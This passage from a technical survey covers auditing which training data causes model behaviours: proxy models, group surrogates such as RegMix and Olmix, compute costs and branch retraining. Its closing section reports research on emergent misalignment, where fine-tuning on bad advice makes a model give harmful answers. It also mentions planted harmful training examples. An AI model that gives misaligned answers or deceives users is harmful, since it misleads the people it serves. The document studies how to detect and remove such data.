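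Khaddaj and colleagues also tested whether small models can be used to attribute a large model's behaviour to single training examples. They again used image classifiers, but computed the scores with TRAK, which relies on gradients rather than retraining. They computed scores from networks of different widths and checked how well each set predicted the largest network's outputs. On ImageNet, the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 as the network supplying the gradients became up to 1,000 times smaller.

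Transfer looks almost perfect here, although even the largest network's own scores reached only 0.21, and estimation error could hide some disagreement between sizes. Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge that better methods might behave differently. The result does not show that a retraining-based surrogate fitted to small language models would predict a large one.

Their experiment with text is more relevant, although it also used gradients. They estimated the value of 80 million text samples with models of 125 million to 760 million parameters, then trained the 760-million-parameter target on the samples with the best scores. Selecting samples with any of these proxies gave much higher accuracy than choosing them at random, but the benefit began to shrink when the proxy used about a quarter of the target's training computation. In the comparison of whole datasets, models still agreed across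 a 175-fold gap. The gaps are not strictly comparable because the two experiments measure different things, but the contrast is what one would expect if choosing documents requires closer agreement between models than choosing a corpus.

### How training settings change the ranking

Developers also train the proxy and the target differently. One important setting is the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's parameters. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in the learning rate can reverse which of two datasets produces the better model. They trained 125-million-parameter models on DCLM, a filtered web corpus, and on a version of it with stricter removal of repetitive text. Models trained on DCLM did better at the lower of two similar learning rates and worse at the higher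 one, both in loss and in average benchmark accuracy.

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal with an approximation for a single training step. Let η be the learning rate. The change in loss on the test text is approximately

change in loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

The quantity a is the dot product of the training and test gradients. It measures how well the direction of the training step matches the direction that would lower the test loss. The quantity b measures how sharply the test loss curves along the step. A long step in a strongly curved direction overshoots and loses part of the gain. The term in a is proportional to η and the term in b to η², so curvature matters little at low learning rates and a great deal at high ones.

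For example, suppose dataset A has a = 10 and b = 4, and dataset B has a = 9 and b = 1 (invented numbers in arbitrary units). At η = 0.1, training on A changes the loss by −0.98 and training on B changes it by −0.895, so A is better. At η = 1, the changes are −8 and −8.5, so B is better. The order flips at η = 2/3.

If the second term causes the flips, a very low learning rate should make rankings more stable. Wang and colleagues tested this on 23 recipes. Ten varied the mixture of sources in the Pile, including six that each left out one source. The others compared web corpora, quality filters and ways of removing repetitive text. They searched for the best training settings separately for each recipe on the target models, which had up to 1 billion parameters.

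Proxies trained at the usual learning rates had a rank correlation below 0.75 with the targets. At learning rates below 10⁻⁴, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three proxy models tested. In the main comparison, between a 125-million-parameter proxy and a 1-billion-parameter target, it rose above 0.95. The paper gives the learning rate for that result as 10⁻⁵ in its introduction but 10⁻⁶ in the caption of the corresponding plot. Both are within the range the paper recommends, and they are 30 and 300 times lower than the usual 3 × 10⁻⁴.

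If the scores follow a normal distribution, a rank correlation of 0.75 means that about 78% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.95 means about 90%. The usual learning rates therefore give a result close to DataDecide's 80%, and the low rates would halve the number of pairs in the wrong order.

Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation by summing the quantity a over the first 2,000 training steps for a small and a large model. At low learning rates, ranking the recipes by this sum gave almost the same order for both models, with a correlation above 0.98. The small model's sum still predicted the large model's final ranking well even at learning rates where the small model's loss had come to predict it poorly.

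Low learning rates help in fitting a surrogate because the results vary less between seeds and the ranking appears early in training. In one test, the correlation was above 0.95 after about 27% of the training steps, so each run could use about a quarter of the compute.

The method has a serious drawback for audits, though, because a model trained at such a low learning rate learns very little. Wang and colleagues call these rates impractical for complete training. The ranking mainly reflects how closely a dataset matches the test text in its effect on the network. That is useful to a developer who wants low average loss, but it would probably not reveal which documents taught a model to mislead users if that behaviour requires abilities a barely trained model lacks.

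Wang and colleagues want to know which recipe would be best if developers tuned the training settings to each one, and they criticise DataDecide for using fixed settings. An auditor, by contrast, is investigating a run that has already taken place with known settings and wants to change only the data, so fixed settings are the right choice. But the proxy still needs its own learning rate, and one that trains it well may not make it respond to data as the target did. An auditor can at least repeat the proxy runs at two or three learning rates and distrust any conclusion that changes.

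### Behaviours that small models do not show

Benchmark scores are convenient for a surrogate to predict because even a weak model gets one. But many behaviours that concern safety researchers require a model to follow instructions, hold a conversation or plan. A proxy with 100 million parameters might never produce a coherent deceptive answer, whatever its training data, and a surrogate would then have nothing to fit.

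Toxic language is an easier case, and researchers have used a 160-million-parameter model to find training tokens linked to it. For behaviours that require more ability, it partly helps to measure something continuous, such as the probability of the right answer, which can rise even while the model still picks the wrong one. Ilyas and colleagues recorded margins on CIFAR-10 for the same reason.

This helps explain why Khaddaj and colleagues found that some proxies' losses on HellaSwag and COPA, a test of cause and effect, correlated highly with the target's even though the proxies were no more accurate than random guessing. A small model's losses can therefore help identify which data would improve a larger model's performance on a task, even if the small model fails at that task.

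Magnusson and colleagues found the same for program code. Small models were almost no help in choosing between recipes when they were scored on whether their programs worked. Comparing them by the probability they assigned to correct programs identified the better recipe for the target about 80% of the time. The same approach was more than 80% accurate on the general benchmarks MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag, using 0.01% of the target's computation.

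For mathematics, however, the probabilities that small models gave to correct solutions did not predict which recipe would make the target solve more problems. They did predict the probabilities that the target gave to correct solutions, with over 80% of pairs in the right order. But an audit normally concerns what a model does, which the small models did not predict in this case.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that small models' benchmark accuracy is noisy or at chance level, and that their loss on general text is a poor guide to later performance. It uses the DataDecide models to look for better measures. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) reports that experiments with tiny models tend to become inaccurate for mathematics and code because the models have not trained enough.

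A continuous measure may also reflect different causes in small and large models. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that the total probability a small model gives to all the answer options, right and wrong, may show how much text on the subject it was trained on. Similarly, a small model may give a higher probability to a deceptive reply because it was trained on many novels with lying characters. A large model might deceive because it has learned, perhaps from quite different documents, to work out what a user believes. The probability of a deceptive reply would rise in both models, and a surrogate fitted to the small one would attribute the rise to the novels.

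An auditor could guard against this by training proxies of several sizes and checking whether the same sources stay important as the behaviour begins to appear. If the behaviour first appears at 7 billion parameters, the proxy has to be about that large. Training a proxy of that size on 140 billion tokens costs about $11,000, so 100 runs cost about $1.1 million. A hundred runs are enough to fit a surrogate with a few dozen groups, but far too few to fit one for individual documents.

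### From one billion parameters to deployed models

The largest targets in these ranking tests have about 1 billion parameters. The table compares their training compute with that of larger models. Magnusson et al. and Khaddaj et al. report the figures for their own runs. The other two figures are calculated from the cost assumptions above.

| Training run | Operations | Relative to DataDecide's largest |
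|---|---|---|
| Khaddaj and colleagues' target, 760 million parameters | 7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.1 |
| DataDecide's target, 1 billion parameters | 7 × 10²⁰ | 1 |
| 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens | 8.4 × 10²² | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 490,000 |

For a small open model of 7 billion parameters, a 1-billion-parameter proxy is within the range of size gaps that these experiments covered, but the target is larger than any they tested. Grok 4 is much further beyond the tested sizes. On ARC Easy, a proxy succeeded despite a 100,000-fold gap, but that was one simple test, and proxies failed on other tasks at far smaller gaps.

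Evidence also suggests that the best data mixture changes systematically with model size. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) found that larger models do best with a higher share of knowledge-rich text and a lower share of mathematics and code. A proxy that is too small would therefore consistently undervalue knowledge-rich sources, and averaging over seeds would not correct this.

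If the shift is regular, researchers may be able to predict it. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted a model of data effects to small runs only and used it to calculate the best mixture for a larger size. At 700 million parameters, the adjusted mixture outperformed the one optimal at 200 million. A similar test at 1 billion parameters also succeeded. This is more promising than the curve-fitting methods in DataDecide, but it concerns only the proportions of a few broad sources, and the target models were no larger than before.

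Abrupt changes would be harder to extrapolate. *Small Models Scout Bottleneck Order for Large-Model Data Control* (Choi, Sung and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Gu and colleagues showing that data mixing can cause sudden transitions that depend on both a source's share of the data and the model's size. A small model could then barely respond to a source that strongly affects the target model.

Short and long runs also differ in how often they repeat data. If a source has 1 billion tokens and makes up 10% of the mixture, a run of 10 billion tokens goes through it once and a run of 100 billion goes through it ten times. The proxy run therefore measures the value of fresh text, while the target run mostly trains on text it has already seen. *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) argues that this is why data-mixture experiments do not scale, though its largest model has only 757 million parameters. Wang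 and colleagues excluded repetition from their tests and left it to future work.

A few experiments from 2026 go beyond 1 billion parameters, but none is a full test of pretraining. Choi and colleagues used a 70-million-parameter model to plan the training of a 12-billion-parameter one, about 170 times larger. Training the large model on a set of narrow skills in the order the small model needed them reduced the number of training tokens by 39%. However, a longer search for the best fixed mixture kept improving results on the small model but did not steadily improve them on the large one. These were short runs of extra training on specific skills, and the comparison of mixtures used only three seeds.

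*From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared seven fine-tuning recipes on models of 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. Of the 21 pairs of recipes, 17 (81%) were in the same order at both sizes, about the same rate as in DataDecide. The best two recipes swapped places, but their scores at 7 billion parameters differed by only 0.02 points. *MergeMix* (2026) chose a data mixture with an 8-billion-parameter model and used it in a late stage of training a 16-billion-parameter model, where it beat a hand-tuned mixture. This is a much weaker test than ranking many mixtures, because it shows only that one mixture succeeded at twice the size.

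Work on pretraining mixtures still uses small target models. *Olmix* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.896 between 30-million-parameter proxies and 1-billion-parameter targets. Checking 25 recipes with one seed each at 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens would cost about $4 million. A large developer could easily afford this check and may already have run it privately. The same check for a model the size of Grok 4 would cost about $17 billion. There appears to be no public ranking of pretraining recipes near that size.

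## Does estimating effects for groups of documents make the problem affordable?

When estimating a coefficient for every document takes too much compute, an auditor can estimate how much each group of documents contributes, where a group is a source, a topic or a website. The surrogate then has a few dozen or a few hundred coefficients instead of billions. Developers already fit surrogates of this kind to decide how much web text, code and scientific writing to use in a training run. One common method is to train many small models on different mixtures and fit a regression that predicts the loss from the mixture. Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026) point out in *LinMix* that a linear fit to such runs is a datamodel for domains, as groups are usually called in this field.

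The inputs are no longer zeros and ones. With k groups, let p₁ to pₖ be the shares of the training tokens that come from each group. The linear surrogate is

predicted output = β₁p₁ + β₂p₂ + … + βₖpₖ, where p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ = 1

Because the shares sum to one, raising one share always lowers another. This also makes a constant term unnecessary, since adding 0.1 to every coefficient has the same effect as adding 0.1 to a constant. *Data Mixing as Mixture Experiment* (Mao and Du, 2026) explains that each coefficient is the predicted output of a model trained on that group alone. Hardly anyone trains such a model, so in practice only the differences between coefficients matter.

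Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forum supplies 2% of the tokens and has a coefficient of 0.30 for the rate of agreement with false claims, while the other groups average 0.10. If the developer drops the forum and scales up everything else, the predicted rate changes by 0.02 × (0.10 − 0.30) = −0.004. If encyclopaedia articles with a coefficient of 0.05 replace the forum, the change is −0.005. An auditor who asks what would have happened without the forum therefore has to specify what replaces it. If nothing replaces it, the run is shorter, which the shares alone can't represent. Ilyas and colleagues' random halves also had a fixed size, but swapping one image among 25,000 leaves the rest of the training set almost unchanged, unlike swapping a large source.

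### RegMix and Olmix

*RegMix* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) presents the best-known group surrogate. It used 17 parts of the Pile, an open collection of text, as follows.

1. They drew 512 random mixtures from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over sets of shares that sum to one. They based it on the actual sizes of the parts but made it broad enough to produce some very lopsided mixtures.
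2. They trained a model of 1 million parameters on 1 billion tokens of each mixture.
3. They measured every model's loss on Pile-CC, the general web text in the Pile.
4. They fitted two regressions to the results, a penalised linear one and LightGBM, which adds up many small decision trees.
5. They used the LightGBM regression to predict the loss for a large number of new mixtures, which takes under ten seconds of processor time per million, and averaged the 100 best.
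6. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 25 billion tokens of the resulting mixture.

That model had a lower loss than any of 64 others of the same size trained on other mixtures. Those 64 models were also the test set for the regressions. The linear regression's predicted ranking of them had a correlation of 0.88 with their actual ranking, and LightGBM's had 0.97. By the usual rule, the 512 small runs took about 2.5 H100-hours, or $7 at the rental price used above, although models this small use a chip inefficiently.

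An auditor should discount these correlations somewhat. The mixtures differed enormously, which makes them easy to rank. Pile-CC was both a training source and the test text, so much of the variation probably came from how much Pile-CC each model was trained on. LightGBM's predictions are better, but they are less useful to an auditor because the model has no single coefficient for each source.

A smaller experiment by Liu and colleagues is closer to what an audit needs. They treated 100 websites as the groups, trained 1,000 small models, and predicted how new mixtures would rank at the same model size, with a correlation of 0.90 using linear regression and 0.995 using LightGBM. They also found that training more models improved predictions more than training each model longer: 512 models trained on 0.2 billion tokens each gave better predictions than 128 models trained on 0.8 billion each.

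*REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gets more data from each run by recording the loss at several points during training. It fits a regression that predicts the next recorded loss from the current one and the mixture, then uses it to change the mixture while the target model trains. With 128 proxy models, the resulting 1-billion-parameter models averaged about 48% on 13 benchmarks, compared with 47.4% for RegMix with 512 proxy models. Part of that gain probably comes from changing the mixture during training, which doesn't help an auditor. Measurements from one run also share a seed, so they provide less information than the same number of separate runs.

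*Olmix*, which the Allen Institute for AI developed for its open Olmo 3 models, examines how small the proxies can be and how many runs the regression needs. Proxies with 30 million parameters had a rank correlation of about 0.90 with 1-billion-parameter targets, but proxies with 1 million had only 0.73. This seems to contradict RegMix, but according to *Olmix* the "1 million" models in RegMix's public code are closer to 15 million parameters. If so, RegMix's 512 runs would cost about $90.

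*Olmix* repeated the procedure with 6, 12, 18 and 24 groups to find how many runs are needed. The number grew in proportion to the number of groups, and 3(k + 1) runs for k groups were enough to find a mixture nearly as good as the best known. The table applies this rule to two kinds of proxy, with costs calculated as before.

| Groups | Runs | 30 million parameters, 3 billion tokens | 7 billion parameters, 140 billion tokens |
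|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 54 | $55 | $0.6 million |
| 24 | 75 | $77 | $0.8 million |
| 288 | 867 | $890 | $9.7 million |
| 1,000 | 3,003 | $3,100 | $34 million |

The last two rows apply the rule to far more groups than that test covered. The rule is also lenient for an auditor's purposes. A developer can choose a good mixture even if the coefficients are wrong for several groups that have little effect on the average, but an auditor may be interested in one of those groups. Even so, a surrogate for a few dozen groups is clearly affordable, and a university laboratory could afford one by using small proxies.

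### Choosing the mixtures

The mixtures in the training runs matter as well as their number. Suppose half of the m runs give a group a low share and the other half a high share, and let s be the standard deviation of the output from all other causes. The standard error of the group's coefficient is then

standard error = 2s / (√m × (high share − low share))

Varying a group's share between 0% and 20% gives a standard error one-tenth as large as varying it between 9% and 11%. The narrower range would need a hundred times as many runs for the same precision.

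Statisticians worked out how to choose such runs long before language models, for products like food, whose taste depends on the proportions of the ingredients. Mao and Du applied these methods to RegMix's published results, using a search algorithm to choose mixtures that would minimise the average variance of the predictions. A typical chosen mixture contains one group alone or two in equal parts. In simulations, about 350 of these runs ranked mixtures as well as RegMix's 512 random ones. The simulated outputs came from a formula that Mao and Du had fitted to RegMix's data, so this result depends on the formula being roughly right. Nobody has yet confirmed the result with new training runs.

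A coefficient can be unreliable when a group's share of the training data hardly varies. In the same analysis, the most favourable coefficient belongs to the Enron emails, which make up under 0.2% of the Pile. Their share must have been close to zero in most of RegMix's runs, but the coefficient describes a model trained only on them. It is therefore probably an extreme extrapolation and weak evidence that the emails are valuable.

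Training on one source alone is rarely practical because most sources are too small. Baniecki and colleagues cap each group at a share that its supply of text allows. To build a run, they shuffle the groups and add each in turn, up to its cap, until the run has enough tokens, leaving out the rest. The next run uses the reverse order, so it contains mostly the groups that the first run omitted.

They compared including or excluding whole groups with Dirichlet sampling, which draws random mixtures, using 1,024 runs of each. The data was 288 groups of web pages, each a combination of a topic and a format, such as news about politics. No regression they tried on the Dirichlet runs predicted rankings with a correlation above 0.39. On the runs that included or excluded whole groups, a plain linear regression did as well as the best alternative. The Dirichlet mixtures all stayed close to the corpus's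 natural proportions, so the models' HellaSwag scores varied only a fifth as much as in the other runs. Each set of runs trained models of 60 million parameters on 2 billion tokens each, which would cost about $1,400 for the whole set.

Omitting groups entirely also suits an auditor, who wants to know what would happen without a group. But this gives the other groups unusual shares, and a coefficient measured on such mixtures may not hold near the target model's actual mixture. For example, if most of a source's effect comes as its share rises from 0% to 2%, the average effect over shares from 0% to 20% understates what removing that 2% would do. *Olmix* found that leaving groups out improved the results when the groups were topics but worsened them when they were curated sources, so neither choice is always best.

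### How much pooling saves

In the earlier illustration, detecting one document with an effect of 0.00001 took 16 million runs. If a group contains 100 such documents, all with equal effects of the same sign, its effect is 0.001, and the same formula gives

m = (2 × 2 × 0.01 / 0.001)² = 40² = 1,600 runs

Pooling 100 documents reduces the number of runs by a factor of 100², or 10,000.

This calculation assumes that the right 100 documents are already in the same group. Dividing a corpus of a billion documents into groups of 100 gives 10 million groups, and estimating their coefficients would require 30 million runs by the rule from *Olmix*. If the compute budget limits us to 1,000 groups, each group contains a million documents, and nearly all of them will be unrelated to the behaviour.

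The cheap proxies in the table also train on very little of each group. A run of 3 billion tokens covers 0.15% of a 2-trillion-token corpus, so if 100 documents are responsible for a behaviour, about 86% of such runs will include none of them. A group's coefficient then describes typical text from that group. This is enough for studying a broad tendency that millions of documents contribute to, but not a behaviour that a few hundred documents can cause. To study that kind of behaviour, each proxy has to train on most of the documents responsible. If a 125-million-parameter model trains on half of a set of one billion documents averaging 500 tokens, one run costs about $360 instead of $1.

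### Dilution and cancellation

A large group's total effect can obscure the effect of the responsible documents within it, even when every run includes them. Suppose two forums have a million posts each. Forum A contains 100 posts that together raise the rate of agreement with false claims by 0.001. Its ordinary posts, which are friendly and informal, raise the rate by another 0.003 in total, so the forum's effect is 0.004. Forum B contains no posts like those 100, but its ordinary posts are friendlier than Forum A's, and its effect is larger, at 0.005.

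An auditor who ranks the forums by their coefficients will investigate B first. More runs would not correct this, because they would only estimate the coefficients, 0.004 and 0.005, more precisely. The average effect of a post in forum A is 0.000000004, which is 1/2,500 of the effect of each responsible post. Removing forum A would lower the rate, but the developer would delete a million posts to remove the 100 responsible ones.

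Opposite effects within a group are worse, because they can cancel out. Suppose a third forum has 500 posts that go along with false claims, each raising the rate by 0.00001, and 500 replies that correct them, each lowering it by the same amount. The total effect is zero, so no number of runs can distinguish the forum from one with no influence. If the auditor had put the two kinds of post in separate groups, the groups would have had effects of +0.005 and −0.005, and detecting each would have taken 64 runs. With 450 corrections instead of 500, the forum's total effect would be 0.0005, which is a tenth of what the agreeing posts contribute and takes 6,400 runs to detect.

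This kind of cancellation is probably common on the web. A correction usually appears on the same page as the mistake, with the same topic and format, so any of the usual ways of dividing a corpus will put both in the same group. A source that a group surrogate estimates to be harmless may therefore contain text that would be harmful without its context. This matters if a later filter removes the corrections and leaves the mistakes.

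### When effects do not add

A linear surrogate predicts the effect of removing two groups by adding their separate effects. For small groups, this often ranks the effects fairly well. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) added up gradient-based estimates for single examples and found that the sums correlated well with the true effects of removing whole groups, although the sums had large errors in magnitude. Their theory shows that this correlation depends on the data and does not hold in general. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) shows that, for random training subsets, the average effect of deleting a group exactly equals the sum of the individual effects plus a residual term.

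When a group contains copies of a document, the sum of their individual effects can be too small or too large. Removing one of two copies changes little, so the sum understates the effect of removing both. If each copy's effect is measured without the other present, the sum counts the same contribution twice. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples to correct for this. On six small combinations of datasets and models, its estimates tracked the results of retraining without a group much better than plain sums did.

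Redundancy between groups also raises the number of runs needed. Suppose a behaviour adds 0.01 to the output whenever at least one of five groups is present, and each run includes every group with probability one half. Including one group changes the output only if the other four are absent, which happens in one run out of 16. Its average effect is therefore 0.01/16, and detecting it takes 4,096 runs instead of the 16 needed for an effect of 0.01.

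Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Effect of Training Data on Deep Learning Predictions*, observed an extreme case with CIFAR-10 images. They planted harmful training examples that made a network misclassify a chosen picture, and the network still misclassified it when they removed up to half of the training data at random. They could measure the effect of the planted examples only with smaller subsets, so they varied the fraction of data included in each run, as Ilyas and colleagues did.

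Whole sources also interact. Mao and Du extended the linear model of RegMix's runs with a term for each pair of sources, proportional to the product of their shares. A penalty like the one in a datamodel kept 63 of the 136 possible pairs. With these terms, the correlation between the linear model's predictions and the ranking of the 1-billion-parameter models rose from 0.88 to 0.975, though the exact gain is uncertain because there were only 64 models.

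The strongest interaction was between scientific papers from arXiv and the web text in Pile-CC. Its coefficient is −2.62, so the predicted loss for a mixture with 10% arXiv and 40% web text is about 0.10 lower (2.62 × 0.1 × 0.4) than the linear terms alone would give. Whether dropping arXiv would help or hurt therefore depends on how much web text the corpus contains, even though arXiv looks like one of the less useful sources when judged by the linear terms alone.

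Seventeen groups have 136 pairs, but 1,000 groups have 499,500. Unless few of the pairs matter, the number of runs needed to estimate their interactions grows faster than the number of groups. An auditor with many groups will usually have to leave most interactions out of the model and accept that some coefficients are only right for mixtures like those in the runs.

### How to draw the groups

The survey *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a domain as one cell in a chosen partition, and notes that a better optimiser cannot recover distinctions that the partition erased. The choice of partition also affects how many runs an audit needs. Suppose 1,000 documents each raise the agreement rate by 0.00001, and the auditor's partition spreads them evenly over some number of groups.

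| Groups that share the 1,000 documents | Effect of each group | Runs for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 16 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 1,600 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 160,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 16 million |

If the documents all come from one website, dividing the corpus by website makes the audit easy, but dividing it by topic might make the audit impossible. The auditor usually won't know beforehand which division is right.

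Using finer groups can make predictions worse, even for developers. *Rethinking Data Mixing from the Perspective of Large Language Models* (2026) clustered documents by their effect on the model's gradients. Prediction error fell as the number of clusters increased from 7 to 11, then rose with more clusters, which the paper attributes to splitting up coherent sets of documents. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lists poor transfer between sets of domains among the field's main problems, so an auditor can't assume that coefficients from a developer's partition will apply to a different one.

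An auditor with a specific suspicion can build a group to test it, for instance by using a classifier to collect every document that agrees with a false claim. This avoids much of the dilution and cancellation, and with only one group to test, a threshold of two standard errors is reasonable. But the test covers only causes the auditor thought of, and a classifier that looks for obvious examples may miss most of the documents responsible, as Park and colleagues' experiment with abstracts suggests.

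### Splitting groups repeatedly

An auditor who doesn't already suspect particular documents could start with large groups, find one with a clear effect, split it, and repeat until only a few documents are left. In the best case, this works well down to a certain group size.

Suppose that 100 of a billion documents each raise the rate by 0.00001, the others have no effect, and each round splits the documents into 1,000 groups. Keeping the chance of any false positive among the 1,000 groups at 5% requires a threshold of 4.06 standard errors. A true effect has to be 5.34 standard errors to have a 90% chance of passing that threshold. If all 100 documents are in the same group in the first two rounds, the numbers of runs needed are as follows.

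| Round | Size of each group | Effect to detect | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million documents | 0.001 | 11,400 |
| 2 | 1,000 documents | 0.001 | 11,400 |
| 3 | 1 document | 0.00001 | 114 million |

At $360 per run, the first two rounds cost about $8 million, which a large developer could afford. They narrow a billion documents to 1,000, few enough for a person to read. The third round still needs enough precision to estimate the effect of a single document, so the first two rounds make it cheaper only by lowering the threshold.

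Later rounds might take fewer runs than this. When a developer adds sources or divides one, *Olmix* keeps the relative shares of the unaffected groups fixed and fits only the rest. Over five such changes, this took 74% fewer runs than starting again each time and kept 95% of the improvement in performance. An auditor could hold the rest of the corpus constant and vary only the parts of the suspect group. This approach works less well if the suspect group and the others affect the same behaviours, because the fixed shares may no longer be right.

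However, the procedure depends on the first round. If the 100 documents are in 100 different groups, each of those groups has an effect of 0.00001. After 11,400 runs, the standard error is about 0.00019, nearly 20 times the effect, so the groups that contain a responsible document will be scattered almost at random through the ranking. The auditor will either find nothing or split a group that stood out for some other reason.

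The method also fails in the same round for the forum with 500 agreeing posts and 500 corrections. Splitting the forum might have revealed both effects, but they sum to zero, so the auditor never splits it. In the dilution example, the auditor would split forum B and search its ordinary posts, while the responsible posts remained in forum A. The auditor could split every group regardless of its coefficient to be safe, but splitting each into 1,000 parts would create a million groups and require about 3 million runs.

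A better defence is to divide the corpus in several ways at once. The 288 groups that Baniecki and colleagues used combine topics with formats, so the same runs can show whether an effect follows a topic across formats or a format across topics. Lin and colleagues extend their method to nested data, such as users and the examples they contributed, and estimate both levels together, so a source would not be discarded just because its examples' effects cancel out. This can reveal a few examples with large effects, because the number of runs the method requires grows with the number of influential examples and only slowly with the size of the dataset. The auditor would still need millions of runs to detect a hundred documents with effects of 0.00001 each, scattered across topics, formats and websites.

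## What can be learned by retraining only the later stages?

An auditor can also save compute by keeping most of the target run and repeating only the end. One way is to start from the finished pretrained model and repeat the fine-tuning with different examples. The other is a *branch run*, in which the auditor loads a checkpoint the developer saved late in pretraining, changes the documents from that point on, and trains to the end.

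Neither method measures the same effect as retraining from scratch. Let E and L be the pretraining data used before and after the checkpoint, and F the fine-tuning data. Let f(E, L, F) be the behaviour of the resulting model, and let ∖G mean that the suspect group G has been removed.

| What the auditor repeats | Effect measured | Question answered |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | f(E, L, F) − f(E∖G, L∖G, F) | What if the model had never seen G? |
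| The end of pretraining, then fine-tuning | f(E, L, F) − f(E, L∖G, F) | What if the model had seen no more of G after the checkpoint? |
| Fine-tuning only | f(E, L, F) − f(E, L, F∖G) | What if this pretrained model had gone through fine-tuning without G? |

Both shortcuts start from a checkpoint of the actual target model, so their results apply to that model and contain much less seed noise. But a branch that covers the last 9% of the tokens gives no information about documents that appeared only earlier in training.

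### The cost of each method

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in *midtraining*, a late stage of pretraining with better text and a renewed learning rate. Each run took about 20,000 H100-hours. The table uses these runs as a worked example, assuming that cost is proportional to tokens and that the rental price is the same as before.

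| What the auditor repeats | Tokens | Share of the run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of pretraining | 550 billion | 100% | $55,000 |
| Midtraining | 50 billion | 9% | $5,000 |
| A short continuation after midtraining | 1 billion | 0.2% | $100 |
| Fine-tuning on a general set of conversations | 4 billion | 0.7% | $400 |
| Fine-tuning on 5,900 short examples | 0.9 million | 0.0002% | $0.09 |

A surrogate for 24 groups needs 75 runs under the rule from *Olmix*. These would cost about $4.1 million as full runs and $370,000 as branches from the start of midtraining. If the behaviour appears only after fine-tuning, the auditor must also fine-tune every branch, which raises the price of the short continuation from $100 to $500.

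The final stage can be a similar share of training for larger models. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model whose final stage used 14.2 billion of about 1.1 trillion tokens, or 1.3%. By the usual rule, repeating that stage would cost about $12,000, compared with $940,000 for the whole run. For a model like Grok 4, a branch that repeats 1% of training would cost about $6.7 million, so a hundred branches would cost as much as training the model again.

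Developers already use branch runs to estimate how useful a new data source is. *Using Scaling Laws for Data Source Utility Estimation in Domain-Specific Pre-Training* (2025) used branches of 2.1 billion to 75 billion tokens, in which about 10% of the text came from the source being tested and the rest repeated earlier data. These runs measure the benefit of adding a source late, but an auditor usually wants to know the effect of a source that was present throughout training.

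### Which bad advice causes emergent misalignment

The most careful experiments repeat a small fine-tuning run, which takes the least compute of the options in the table. Several concern *emergent misalignment*, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. For example, a model fine-tuned only on insecure code may start giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to code.

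In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked which training examples are responsible for the misalignment. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, then asked it 44 unrelated questions, ten times each, and had another language model grade the answers. Over 95% of its answers were acceptable before the fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned afterwards.

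Paulo and colleagues scored each example by using gradients, rather than a datamodel, to estimate how much it had pushed the model towards misaligned answers. For each test of the scores, they removed a fifth of the examples and retrained 12 times, with four initialisations and three data orders.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | almost unchanged |
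| The most influential fifth, by gradient score | about 40% |
| The least influential fifth, by gradient score | almost 55% |
| The fifth that a harmfulness classifier rated most harmful | no significant change |
| The fifth that the classifier rated least harmful | about 47% |

The scores were informative across their whole range. When Paulo and colleagues trained on one tenth of the examples at a time, the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate 20 percentage points above that of a random tenth, and the least influential tenth a rate 20 points below. Computing the scores from only half of the test questions gave much the same results.

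However, removing the 1,180 most influential examples still left a model that gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 295, produced slightly more misalignment than training on all of them. The examples are therefore so redundant that the behaviour doesn't depend on any particular few. A linear surrogate would also have trouble with this dataset, because a small part of it has as much effect as the whole.

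Even here, a datamodel for single examples would take many runs. If removing 1,180 examples lowers the rate by 5 points, each example accounts for about 0.004 points on average. If the standard deviation between runs is 3 points, detecting that effect at two standard errors would take about 8 million runs. Each run trains on half the examples and costs about four cents, so training would cost roughly $300,000, not including the cost of testing 8 million models.

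It is hard to tell what makes an example influential. In the samples that Paulo and colleagues show, the most influential advice tends to be absurd, such as telling a landscaper to learn interior design only from television. The least influential is often merely unhelpful, such as recommending a beginner's course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. Overconfidence and obvious wrongness correlated moderately with the gradient scores, but choosing examples by those qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by score.

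Recognising harmful examples is also different from predicting their effect. In a mixture of good and bad advice, the classifier told the two apart almost perfectly and the gradient scores did less well, but removing the examples with the highest gradient scores lowered misalignment slightly more than removing those the classifier flagged. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, planted harmful examples in a fine-tuning set and tested whether attribution methods ranked them first. Their own method found nearly all of them, but this does not show how much the model would have changed without each one.

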